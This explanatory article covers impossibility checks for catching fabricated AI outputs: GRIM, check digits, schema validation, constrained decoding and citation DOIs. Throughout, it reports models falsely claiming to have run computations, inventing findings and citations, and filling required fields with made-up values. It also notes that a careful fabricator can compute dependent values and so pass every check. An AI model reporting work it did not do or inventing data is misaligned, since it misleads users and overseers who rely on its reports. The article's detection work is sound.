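# Impossibility checks on fabricated AI outputs

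## What an impossibility check is

An impossibility check rejects an AI model's output if it breaks a rule that every true output must obey. Whoever runs the check does not need to know the right answer. For example, an accountant can see that a column of figures does not add up without knowing what the firm sold, and a reader who has never heard of a study can sometimes show that its reported average is impossible. These checks are useful because language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes invent facts, measurements or finished work and present them as fluently as real ones. Looking up every claim takes time and requires an outside source, which may not exist for unpublished material.

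Suppose someone asks a model to summarise a small drug trial and gets this back (the example is invented):

> The trial began on Tuesday 14 March 2024 with 20 patients, of whom 12 took the drug and 9 took a placebo. In the first week the 20 patients had an average of 3.47 headaches each.

The example contains three impossible details, though it reads well enough. 14 March 2024 was a Thursday, as anyone can work out from the rules of the calendar. Twelve and nine make 21, not 20. The average is also wrong, because the total number of headaches must be a whole number, and a whole number divided by 20 is always a multiple of 0.05. Sixty-nine headaches give an average of 3.45 and seventy give 3.50, so no total gives 3.47.

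Finding these faults did not require finding the trial, or even knowing whether it took place.

### Fabrication

Fabrication here means unsupported content that a model presents as fact, measurement or completed work, intentionally or not. Writers on research misconduct use the word more narrowly. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, reserve "data fabrication" for intentional attempts to create false data. Intent is a poor criterion for model outputs because nobody can infer it from an error such as a wrong weekday.

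Research on language models more often uses the broader term hallucination, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. In their scheme, a model that reports a woman's journey to Mars in 2022 has fabricated an event, while one that names the wrong capital of Saudi Arabia has contradicted a known fact. They also point out that an unsupported addition can be accurate. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model might add the year in which Jane Austen finished the manuscript, and the year might be right even though the source text never gave it. An invented value can therefore be true by luck, and a false value can come from a misreading rather than fabrication. Impossibility checks detect only some false values, whether or not those values were fabricated.

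The words "completed work" in the definition matter more as models take on longer tasks. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search through stored model responses for statements that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. A response counted as fabricated if it stated as fact that a run had been completed, and as honest if it hedged, announced an intention or worked the sum by hand. Of 26 flagged responses, ten met the criterion for fabrication, and two domain experts confirmed all ten. The search picked up only certain wordings, so the ten cases show that the behaviour occurs but give little indication of how often.

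### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Each check tests a rule, called its constraint, such as "the parts must sum to the total". A constraint is a necessary condition for truth, meaning that every true output satisfies it, so a failure proves that something is wrong. It is almost never a sufficient condition, so an output that passes may still be false.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies on software tests that involve language models, uses leap years as a running example. Every leap year is divisible by 4, so a program that reports 2023 as a leap year must be wrong. A program that reports 1900 as a leap year passes this check, because 1900 is divisible by 4, but it is also wrong, because century years must be divisible by 400 as well. Passing the check therefore doesn't confirm that an answer is correct.

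Software testers have worked with this asymmetry for decades. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is that for many programs nobody knows the right output in advance. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 significant figures, and the tester has no table giving the sine of 1.234 to that precision. The sine of π − x must equal the sine of x, so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results. A mismatch beyond rounding error proves a fault, even though the tester still doesn't know the correct digits.

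Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot grade. If a forecasting model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is bad. A checker can tell this before the tournament is played, but cannot tell from the rule alone which forecast is bad.

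The two literatures use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. By these definitions, an impossibility check is complete but not sound. Fluri and colleagues use "soundness" for what Barr and colleagues call completeness, because they are describing the bugs a test reports, all of which are real, rather than the outputs it accepts.

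### What a failure leaves open

The drug trial could still have taken place much as the summary describes, with an ordinary explanation for each of the three faults. One mistyped digit in the year would account for the weekday, since 14 March fell on a Tuesday in 2023. One of the 20 patients may have lost the headache diary, and 66 headaches among the remaining 19 give the reported average of 3.47. Someone may also have typed 9 for 8.

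National statistical offices deal with this every day, because survey forms come back full of figures that cannot all be right. They call their constraints edit rules. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus note in *The editing of statistical data* (2011) that an annual business survey typically has about a hundred variables and thirty or more rules such as "profit equals turnover minus total costs". When a form breaks that rule, at least one of the figures is wrong, but the rule does not show which. The usual remedy, from Fellegi and Holt (1976), is to change the fewest values that will make the record satisfy every rule. This is a sensible way to repair a data file, but it is still a guess about where the error lies. It does not help with the trial, because changing any one of 20, 12 and 9 would restore the sum.

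The causes that de Waal and colleagues list are mistakes rather than inventions. Respondents misread questions, type digits in the wrong order, forget minus signs, or report euros where the form wants thousands of euros. A model can make similar mistakes when it copies figures from a document. The checking program can also make mistakes, such as reading the 9 in "9 hospitals" as the number of patients on placebo.

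The constraint itself may also be mistaken. If 3.47 was a statistically adjusted average, the rule about whole numbers doesn't apply to it. If one patient switched from placebo to the drug and the trial counted that patient in both groups, then 12 and 9 are correct. Even the rule that February never has 30 days has an exception, because Sweden had a 30 February in 1712 after a botched change of calendar. A program that enforced the rule would reject a true Swedish record from that day. When a check flags a true output, it is a false alarm. A failed check therefore proves only that the output, the constraint, or the reading of the text is wrong. How strongly it shows that the output is wrong depends on how well the other two can be ruled out.

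For these reasons, a failed check justifies rejecting the output or sending it for review, but does not by itself justify calling it fabricated. For human scientists, where the stakes of an accusation are higher, Crone and Green likewise say that an anomaly in the data is not enough to conclude that misconduct occurred.

### Where the boundary runs

An impossibility check may use the output, the model's input, and records the system already holds, such as a log of the commands an agent ran. It may not query a registry, a database or a search engine for the true answer, which would make it a lookup. Lookups are often the better test where a source exists, but they depend on the source being complete, current and reachable. An impossibility check uses only information that is available when the output arrives, so it can run on every output.

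Some impossibility checks use outside information in a limited way. Matching a weekday to a date requires a calendar, but a few lines of arithmetic can reproduce the calendar, and it holds no information about the trial. A constraint may also contain a fact that someone looked up beforehand, such as the peak speed of a chip. The test still counts as an impossibility check because it fetches nothing when it runs, though it will produce false alarms if the fact is outdated.

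Checking a quotation can be either an impossibility check or a lookup. If the user supplied the document, a program can search it for the quoted words, and their absence proves the quotation wrong. If the program must first fetch the document from the web, the same comparison is a lookup. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked a model to find planted errors in academic papers, and it reported a "telepathic squirrel" that none of the papers contained. Searching the text of the papers can catch this kind of fabrication. A program can also test whether a reference number has a permitted form without a lookup, but it has to check the registry to find out whether the number was ever issued.

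Checks against activity logs need more care because a log may be incomplete. If a model says it ran a test suite and the log shows no such run, the statement is false, provided the log records everything the model could have done. If the model could have worked outside the logged environment, the missing entry is suspicious but doesn't prove the statement false.

Features that are unusual but possible are warning signs. A clinic visit on a Sunday is one, because most clinics close on Sundays but some do not. Statistical offices draw the same distinction between hard and soft edit rules, and Scholtus, writing for Statistics Canada, gives an example of each. Profit must equal turnover minus total costs by definition, so every record that breaks this hard rule contains an error. Profit above 60% of turnover breaks a soft rule, since it is implausible but occasionally true. Automatic systems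 had tended either to ignore soft rules, and so miss errors, or to enforce them as if they were hard, and so mark correct values as wrong. The same choice arises when screening model outputs. Warning signs are worth collecting, but even ten of them together do not make an output impossible, and a system that rejects outputs because of them can no longer guarantee that every rejected output contains an error.

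Asking a second model whether the summary looks right is a different kind of check. It can be done without a search engine, but the second model can reject a true summary and accept an impossible one, so its rejection proves nothing. Mughal and Bilal ask what authority one could cite to defend the verdict. For the 21 patients, that authority is addition. "LLM as a judge", the common name for using a language model as a grader, describes how a verdict is produced but not what it is based on, which may be a written specification or only what the model absorbed in training.

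A panel of models also repairs the weakness less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for equally correlated errors, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result, since 10 divided by 2.89 is about 3.5.

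Models can help build impossibility checks by extracting numbers from a text or proposing constraints. The verdict then depends on the constraint, which a person can and should inspect, because a rule that a model guessed can look identical to one taken from a specification.

### The chance that an invented value passes

A constraint's pass probability is the chance that an invented value satisfies it by accident. How much the constraint can catch depends first on this probability.

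The oldest well-known example is casting out nines, a check on arithmetic that the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around the year 950. To check that 347 × 28 = 9,716, you add the digits of each number, and keep adding until one digit remains. 347 gives 14 and then 5; 28 gives 10 and then 1; 9,716 gives 23 and then 5. Since 5 × 1 = 5, the result passes. If the answer had been 9,726, its digits would have led to 6, and the mismatch would have proved an error. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so adding a number's digits preserves its remainder. A wrong answer can have the same remainder as the right one, so the pass probability for a random error is about 1/9. Errors that are not random can pass far more often. Swapping two digits never changes their sum, so 9,176 passes, as does every other transposition.

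If a fabricator picks the weekday for a date at random, it passes with probability 1/7, as long as either the dates or the weekdays are spread evenly over the week. If both come only from Monday to Friday, as they might for office appointments, the probability rises to 1/5. A decimal check digit, a final digit calculated from the other digits of an identification number, has ten possible values, so a random one passes with probability 1/10.

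Several constraints together catch more than one alone. If an output contains k independent constraints and an invented value passes each with probability p, all of them pass with probability p^k, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − p^k.

| Number of constraints (k) | Weekdays, p = 1/7 | Check digits, p = 1/10 | A weak constraint, p = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 99% | 19% |
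| 3 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 65.1% |

When the constraints differ, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. An invented weekday and an invented check digit both pass with probability 1/70, so the chance of catching at least one is 98.6%. Even a constraint that nine out of ten inventions pass becomes useful if an output has enough independent places to apply it.

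The formula applies only if the tests are independent, though. A report that repeats the same date and weekday ten times provides only one test. Or suppose that a model invents a schedule of ten weekly visits, picks a weekday for the first at random, and gives the rest the same weekday. Because the dates are seven days apart, the weekdays are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 6/7, about 86%, whereas the formula gives near certainty.

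A larger difficulty is that the formula assumes invention at random. In each constraint some values are free and another depends on them: the date fixes the weekday, the total and one group fix the other group, and the number of headaches and patients fixes the average. A fabricator who makes up the free values and calculates the dependent ones satisfies the constraint every time. Then p = 1, and 1 − 1^k is zero however large k grows. Here is the drug trial again after three small calculations:

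> The trial began on Thursday 14 March 2024 with 20 patients, of whom 12 took the drug and 8 took a placebo. In the first week the 20 patients had an average of 3.45 headaches each.

The trial no longer has any of the faults, but it is still fictitious. Current models can easily do the arithmetic involved. The percentages in the table measure the chance of catching a careless fabricator. We can only learn how often models are careless in this way by observing them.

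Some fabrications contain no dependent value. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) documents one incident, from production use of Anthropic's model Fable 5, in which accurate tables of numbers appeared alongside invented claims about structure. Adding up the tables would not have exposed the invented claims, because the numbers were right.

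## Schemas, formats and check digits

Software that takes in a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format, commonly JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. A developer writes a schema that lists the fields a record must have and what each field may contain, and a program called a validator checks every record against it.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to turn scanned visit notes into records. One scan comes out blank, and the model returns this (the example is invented):

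```
{"patient_id": "P-0412", "visit_date": "2024-03-14",
 "group": "placebo", "age": 47, "headaches": 3}
```

The clinic's schema makes all five fields required and has a rule for each.

| Field | Rule | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| patient_id | "P-" and four digits | pattern |
| visit_date | four digits, two digits, two digits, with hyphens | pattern |
| group | "drug" or "placebo" | permitted values |
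| age | whole number from 18 to 90 | type and range |
| headaches | whole number, 0 or more | type and range |

The record passes every test, although the model invented every value in it. The validator would have rejected an age of "forty-seven", an age of 470, a group called "control" or a record with no date, but it never compares the record with the scan. The date pattern also accepts impossible dates such as 2024-02-31, and no rule here checks one field against another.

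A failed schema test is often poor evidence that a value is false, because many schema rules only govern format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) asked small models to extract data from a receipt, and two of them returned prices as text (such as "4.98") where the schema required a number (4.98). The software may have to reject such a record even though the price is correct.

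### Constrained decoding

Developers can now prevent most format failures instead of detecting them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one. Constrained decoding restricts the choice. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) sets it out as a loop:

1. The system works out how far through the schema the text has got.
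2. It finds the tokens that could come next in a valid record.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that marks the end.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a small example. Only two characters can follow the opening brace of a JSON object: a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which leaves the object empty. The clinic's schema has required fields, so the system would also mask the closing brace. At the "group" field, the system masks everything except the beginnings of "drug" and "placebo".

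Masking can turn an honest answer into an invented one. Suppose the model, given the blank scan, assigns a probability of 90% to "unknown", 6% to "placebo" and 4% to "drug" (treating each word as one token). The schema doesn't permit "unknown", so the system masks it and scales up the other two until they add to 100%. The model now writes "placebo" with probability 60% and "drug" with probability 40%, and the finished record doesn't show this uncertainty. Similarly, if the system enforces numeric ranges, a model that was about to write an age of 470, which a check could catch, has to write a possible age instead.

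OpenAI promises developers that outputs from its version, Structured Outputs, will always follow the schema, with no required field missing and no value outside the permitted list. Chavan's five small models produced valid records in 79% to 100% of tasks without masking and in 100% with it, though there were only 14 tasks. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the form of a completed text, but doesn't ensure that the model finishes or that the content is correct. A validator can therefore still catch a record that stopped halfway.

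For completed records, though, a valid format is no longer evidence that the values are true. A check can help distinguish true outputs from false ones only if they pass at different rates, and here both always pass.

### How often valid records are wrong

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. On 5,000 text passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned a valid record 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were correct throughout. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct values, at 83.0%. On meeting transcripts, no model got more than 23.7% of values right. In one case, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35".

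These figures overstate the errors somewhat. Singh and colleagues required exact matches, so they marked "United States" wrong where the answer key had "American", and marked correct list items wrong if they were in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on the text passages. The benchmark comes from JigsawStack, a company that entered its own model. Newer models have since overtaken those it tested. But the gap between form and content appeared in all 21 models.

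In most of these tests, the models only saw the schema in the prompt. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program. Two models already produced a valid format every time, and enforcement changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For a third, Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

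With very small models, enforcing a schema can make the content worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters a set of short puzzles, such as two-step sums. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a separate test, one of the models turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

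In Chavan's tests, by contrast, masking made the content more accurate in most of the models. The tasks probably explain the difference. Many of the failures in Chavan's tests were errors of form, such as the prices in quotation marks, which masking repairs. Ray's puzzles had to be worked out in steps, and the schema left room only for the answer. Chavan also found that masking did not repair everything. When asked to send an e-mail, one model produced a valid request whose message read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

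Prompting alone can produce the same trade-off. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five prompting strategies across 22 models and found that the strategies that got weaker models to produce a valid structure also increased the number of wrong values.

### Required fields with no "unknown"

The error rates above mix misreadings with inventions. *ExtractBench* (2026) separates omissions, where the model leaves out something the source contains, from hallucinations, where the correct entry is null (JSON's marker for an empty value) but the model enters a value. A schema that requires a value and doesn't permit null rules out the correct entry in the second case.

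Developers can easily write a schema that forces a model to invent values without meaning to. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted that a schema had to list every field as required. Developers could still add null as a permitted value, but they had to remember to do so. Some prompts include instructions to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs the model to fill a required field it can't read with a default. The default for text is a row of hash signs, which a reader can recognise, but for a field with a list of permitted values it is normally the first value on the list, which looks like any other answer.

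*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether required fields push models to invent answers. It showed 13 models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Any concrete answer therefore had to be invented. The models answered in prose, in a schema that permitted "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a schema that required a value.

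| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with "insufficient evidence" permitted | Invented with a value required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that the schema was the cause, because it almost never invented a reaction when it had another way to answer. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give weaker evidence. They invented a reaction in 100% of their answers with the required fields, but also in most of their prose answers, so the fields added at most 35 points. Haiku's rate was 0%, but it broke the format by replying in prose all 40 times.

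Whether the model fabricated an entry also depended on the type of field. Usman gave GPT-5.5 twenty support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all twenty, because that field accepted only a fixed list of moods. It never invented the customer's words, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". A free-text field lets a model report that data is missing even if the designer didn't plan for that.

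Usman's inputs were artificial, with between 20 and 53 trials for each figure. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, used real documents and eight open-weight models, and registered their main tests in advance. They asked the models for lists, such as all the requests in an e-mail. On 105 documents with nothing to list, the models still listed something in 34.9% of outputs. The rate rose to 42.3% when the models were only shown a schema with a minimum of one item, and to 82.4% when the system enforced it. Permitting "N/A" under enforcement lowered the rate to 30.0%.

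That is a better result than Usman's, whose open-weight models mostly ignored the option. Barali and Paudel's prompt told the models when to use "N/A", which may partly explain the difference. The option worked less well when the document held some items but fewer than the schema required, cutting the share of lists with too many entries from 90.1% to 51.0%. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document that didn't belong in the list, as when a model listed "Thanks, Alan" among the requests in an e-mail.

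Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers can also make it less likely to decline, even when the list includes that option. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small models to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the question. Restricting the output to those eleven answers reduced correct use of "None" in four of six comparisons, by up to 29.5 points. This was partly because the restriction also confined the model to a single line, which alone lowered correct use by 20 points in one comparison.

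Training may also contribute. According to *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026), training on records whose fields are always filled biases a model towards the most common value when the input gives no evidence. Adding an "ambiguous" value to the schema and relabelling the training examples that lacked evidence reduced prediction error on the affected content by 21% to 58%.

Any field that the source may leave blank therefore needs an "unknown" option, but a model may not use it. Usman recommends measuring how often each model uses it. The clinic could do this by feeding its system blank scans.

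### Check digits

A schema can test only the general shape of most values. Identifiers with check digits allow a stricter test, because a program can recalculate those digits from the rest of the identifier.

The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, works this way. Take the made-up number 978-1-234-56789, which still lacks its check digit. Multiply the twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, and add the results:

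9 + 21 + 8 + 3 + 2 + 9 + 4 + 15 + 6 + 21 + 8 + 27 = 133.

The check digit brings the sum to a multiple of 10. Here the sum is 133 without it, so the check digit must be 7. This means 978-1-234-56789-7 passes and the other nine endings fail. Changing any single digit breaks the rule. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the sum by twice their difference, so the swap also breaks the rule unless the digits differ by 5, as 1 and 6 do.

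Check digits have exposed fabricated references. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at the hacker conference 39C3, Schindler described building a tool to find broken ISBNs in the encyclopedia. Schindler expected to find typing errors, but the tool also found passages written by language models, because the models often got the check digit wrong. The check misses a fabricated reference if the model calculates the digit correctly or copies the ISBN of a real but unrelated book. It can also flag real books, because publishers have occasionally printed invalid ISBNs.

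International bank account numbers, or IBANs, use a stronger test. Take the Norwegian specimen number NO93 8601 1117 947:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 86011117947NO93.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. N becomes 23 and O becomes 24, which gives 86011117947232493.
3. Divide by 97. The number is valid only if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

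A random number passes the test about once in 97 tries, compared with once in 10 for an ISBN. The test also catches every swap of neighbouring digits in the account number.

### Identifiers that encode dates

arXiv, an online archive of research papers, builds the date into its identifiers. Since April 2007 each has begun with two digits for the year and two for the month in which the archive issued it, followed by a full stop and a serial number, which has had five digits since 2015. A paper numbered 2603.01234 would date from March 2026. No paper can have the number 2613.01234, because there is no thirteenth month, and in December 2026 none can yet have a number that begins with 2704.

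Of the 10,000 possible four-digit beginnings of an arXiv number, only 237 stand for a month from April 2007 to December 2026, so digits chosen at random would pass 2.4% of the time. The test is much weaker in practice, because a model that has seen many arXiv numbers is likely to start a fabricated one with a valid date. A mismatch between that date and the year in the citation is only a warning sign, since researchers often post a paper well before or after a journal publishes it.

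### DOIs and the GPT-4o citations

Most journal articles have a DOI, or digital object identifier. It consists of "10.", a number for the organisation that registered it, a slash and then almost any characters the publisher chooses. It has no check digit. A format test can reject a DOI with no slash but will accept "10.1234/anything".

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders, then searched for each of the 176 works it cited (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They found no trace of 35 of them (19.9%). GPT-4o had given DOIs for 33 of the 35, of which 21 worked but led to unrelated articles and 12 were invalid.

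An invalid DOI may have the wrong form, or it may have the right form but belong to nothing.

| Test | Lookup needed? | Fabricated citations caught, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The DOI has the right form | No | at most 12 |
| The DOI leads somewhere | Yes | 12 |
| The DOI leads to the cited work | Yes | 33 |
| A search finds the cited work | Yes | 35 |

The format test would probably catch far fewer than 12, because a DOI's format is easy to imitate. A check digit would have helped with some of the 12, but it could not have caught the other 21, which were genuine DOIs attached to the wrong works and so would have had correct check digits.

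GPT-4o is an old model, so its fabrication rate is a poor guide to current ones. In the study, GPT-4o gave DOIs for 135 real works, and 51 of those DOIs were wrong, so a bad DOI doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated. A lookup that compared each DOI with the cited work would flag 84 citations, of which only 33, or 39%, were fabricated. All 84 need correcting, but a system that discarded them as fabrications would lose 51 real works.

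## Arithmetic that reported numbers must obey

Few numbers in a report have a check digit, but arithmetic often links them. A total depends on its parts, a percentage on a count, and an average on the number of people it covers. A program can test these links whenever an output gives enough of the numbers involved.

### Totals, percentages and differences

People also break the rule that parts must sum to their total. *Statistical heartburn* (2017), a reanalysis of four articles from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about diners at a pizza buffet, found that the numbers of diners in each group did not agree within or between the articles. In 2012 the same lab had reported how many carrots children took at lunch, how many they ate and how many they left. The number eaten should have equalled the number taken minus the number left, but it was higher. A 2018 correction fixed the subtraction.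 More strangely, in the data behind the corrected article, all 12 children in one group at one site had taken exactly 20 carrots. The journal retracted the article within months.

A percentage can be impossible even if the output never gives the count behind it. Suppose a report says that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement. Rounded to one decimal place, 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%, so no whole number of people gives 29.1%.

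Correct percentages may not sum to exactly 100 after rounding. For example, three equal groups are each reported as 33.3%, which adds up to 99.9%. Rounding to one decimal place changes each figure by at most 0.05, so a checker should allow a gap of up to 0.05 for each percentage in the sum. It should skip the test if people could choose more than one answer, because the total may then be well over 100.

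Differences need a similar allowance for rounding. If a score rose from 12.4 to 15.0, subtracting gives an increase of 2.6, but 2.7 is also possible, since the unrounded scores might have been 12.36 and 15.04. An increase of 2.8 is impossible. With percentages, a checker must also determine whether the text reports a change in percentage points or a relative change. A rise from 20% to 25% is 5 percentage points but also a 25% increase, so a program that confuses the two will reject true statements.

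### The GRIM test

In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) turned the whole-number rule for averages into a general check. GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, applies to data that come in whole numbers, such as counts of headaches or answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Let N be the number of people and S the sum of their answers. The mean is S/N, and S must be a whole number. A mean M printed to two decimal places stands for any value from M − 0.005 up to M + 0.005, so S must lie between

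(M − 0.005) × N and (M + 0.005) × N.

If there is no whole number in that interval, no set of answers could have produced the mean.

Brown and Heathers illustrate this with an invented experiment in which 28 people drank Kool-Aid and then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that pigs can fly. The reported mean was 5.19. The answers were whole numbers, so their sum must be one too, but a mean that rounds to 5.19 would need a sum between 145.18 and 145.46. The closest possible means are 5.18 (145/28) and 5.21 (146/28).

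A program can run the test in four steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 145.
3. Divide by the number of people and round to two decimals: 145/28 = 5.18.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean. 5.18 is not 5.19, so the mean fails.

The same arithmetic gives the probability that a made-up mean passes the check. Two decimal places allow 100 endings, from .00 to .99. With 28 people, the fractional part of the mean must be one of 28 values (0/28, 1/28 and so on up to 27/28). These are about 0.036 apart, so they round to 28 different endings, and a fabricator who picks an ending at random passes with probability 28/100. In general, the probability is N/100 for a group of N people, if N is less than 100. The probability that several independent means all pass is the product of their individual probabilities.

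| People in the group (N) | One invented mean passes | Three all pass | Six all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 28 | 28% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 75% | 42.2% | 17.8% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At N = 100 the interval for S is exactly 1 wide, so it always contains a whole number and every mean passes. The test can still be useful for larger studies, because a study of 200 people may report separate means for four groups of 50. With one decimal place the test stops working at 10 people, and with three it stops at 1,000. A developer who controls the format of a model's output can therefore strengthen the test by asking for a third decimal.

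A fabricator who prefers round numbers will pass more often than the table suggests, since .00 is always possible and .50 is possible for any even number of people.

### Scales, rounding and group sizes

Psychologists often ask several questions about one topic and average the answers. With L questions and N people, the mean is a whole number divided by L × N, so the checker must use L × N in place of N. Brown and Heathers give an example in which 21 people answered three questions and the reported mean was 3.77. The product is 63, and 3.77 × 63 = 237.51, which rounds to 238. Since 238/63 rounds to 3.78, the mean is impossible. With five questions and 25 people, the product is 125, and the test can't rule out any mean reported to two decimals.

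Overlooking this rule produces false alarms. If each of the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers had answered three questions, a mean of 5.19 would have been possible, because 436/84 = 5.190. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a real dispute. A critic applied GRIM to experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal and judged several of the reported means impossible. The experimenters replied that each rating combined two or three answers, and with the larger divisor some of those means were possible.

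Some means fall exactly halfway between two printable values, and these can be rounded in different ways. Thirteen divided by 8 is 1.625, which most people round to 1.63. Some software, including the statistics language R, rounds such cases to the nearest even digit and prints 1.62. Brown and Heathers accepted either. The choice can decide the result. In one trial with 40 patients per group, the reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 pass only if halves may round down (227/40 = 5.675 and 231/40 = 5.775). *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* counts them as "borderline failures". The lenient rule is safer for a program that rejects outputs automatically, because a true output might have come from software that uses either rounding method.

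Dropping a trailing zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes if the writer rounded to one decimal place, but 3.40 fails. Programs that load a JSON record usually store 3.40 as 3.4, so a checker should work from the model's original text.

The number of people used in the check must also be the number who contributed to that particular mean, as with the lost headache diary in the invented drug trial. The data must also be whole numbers. Ages are a common source of error because some researchers record completed years and others calculate a decimal age from the date of birth.

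### The original survey

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 articles published in three leading psychology journals between 2011 and 2015. They chose articles containing the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale, because these were likely to report whole-number data. They set aside 189 that had no suitable data or only large samples, so GRIM could check only 27% of the articles, even though the selection favored it.

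Brown and Heathers could test 71 articles, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible mean. They rated the problems as minor in 15, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. They then asked for the data behind the 21 moderate and substantial cases. They got data for eight and enough information to check a ninth.

All nine articles contained reporting errors. Brown and Heathers traced most of the inconsistencies to ordinary mistakes and called none of the nine fabricated. Some researchers had given the wrong group size, for instance by leaving out participants without updating the reported number. Others had copied figures wrongly. In one case a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so the calculation for one group included the other group's mean and standard deviation as if they were two more participants. Brown and Heathers themselves mistook one multi-question scale for a single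 question.

The nine known cases suggest that an impossible mean from a human author is usually a sign of carelessness. However, nobody outside the research teams saw the data for the other 12 articles, and a researcher who had invented data would have had good reason not to send it. Consistent with carelessness, Crone (2025) later found in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* that GRIM was no better than chance at telling retracted psychology articles from legitimate ones.

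### Standard deviations and reconstructed data

Reports usually give a standard deviation (SD) beside each mean to show how widely the values spread around it. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended GRIM to SDs. Anaya used a computer to list the possible spreads for each group size and found a repeating pattern. The test checks whether the mean passes GRIM, whether the SD is possible for that group size, and whether the SD is possible together with that mean.

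*GRIMMER_test*, a function for R, uses a method that Aurélien Allard developed in 2018. Its basis is that the squares of whole numbers are whole numbers, so their sum must be whole too. The usual formula for the SD, rearranged, gives that sum:

sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + S²/N.

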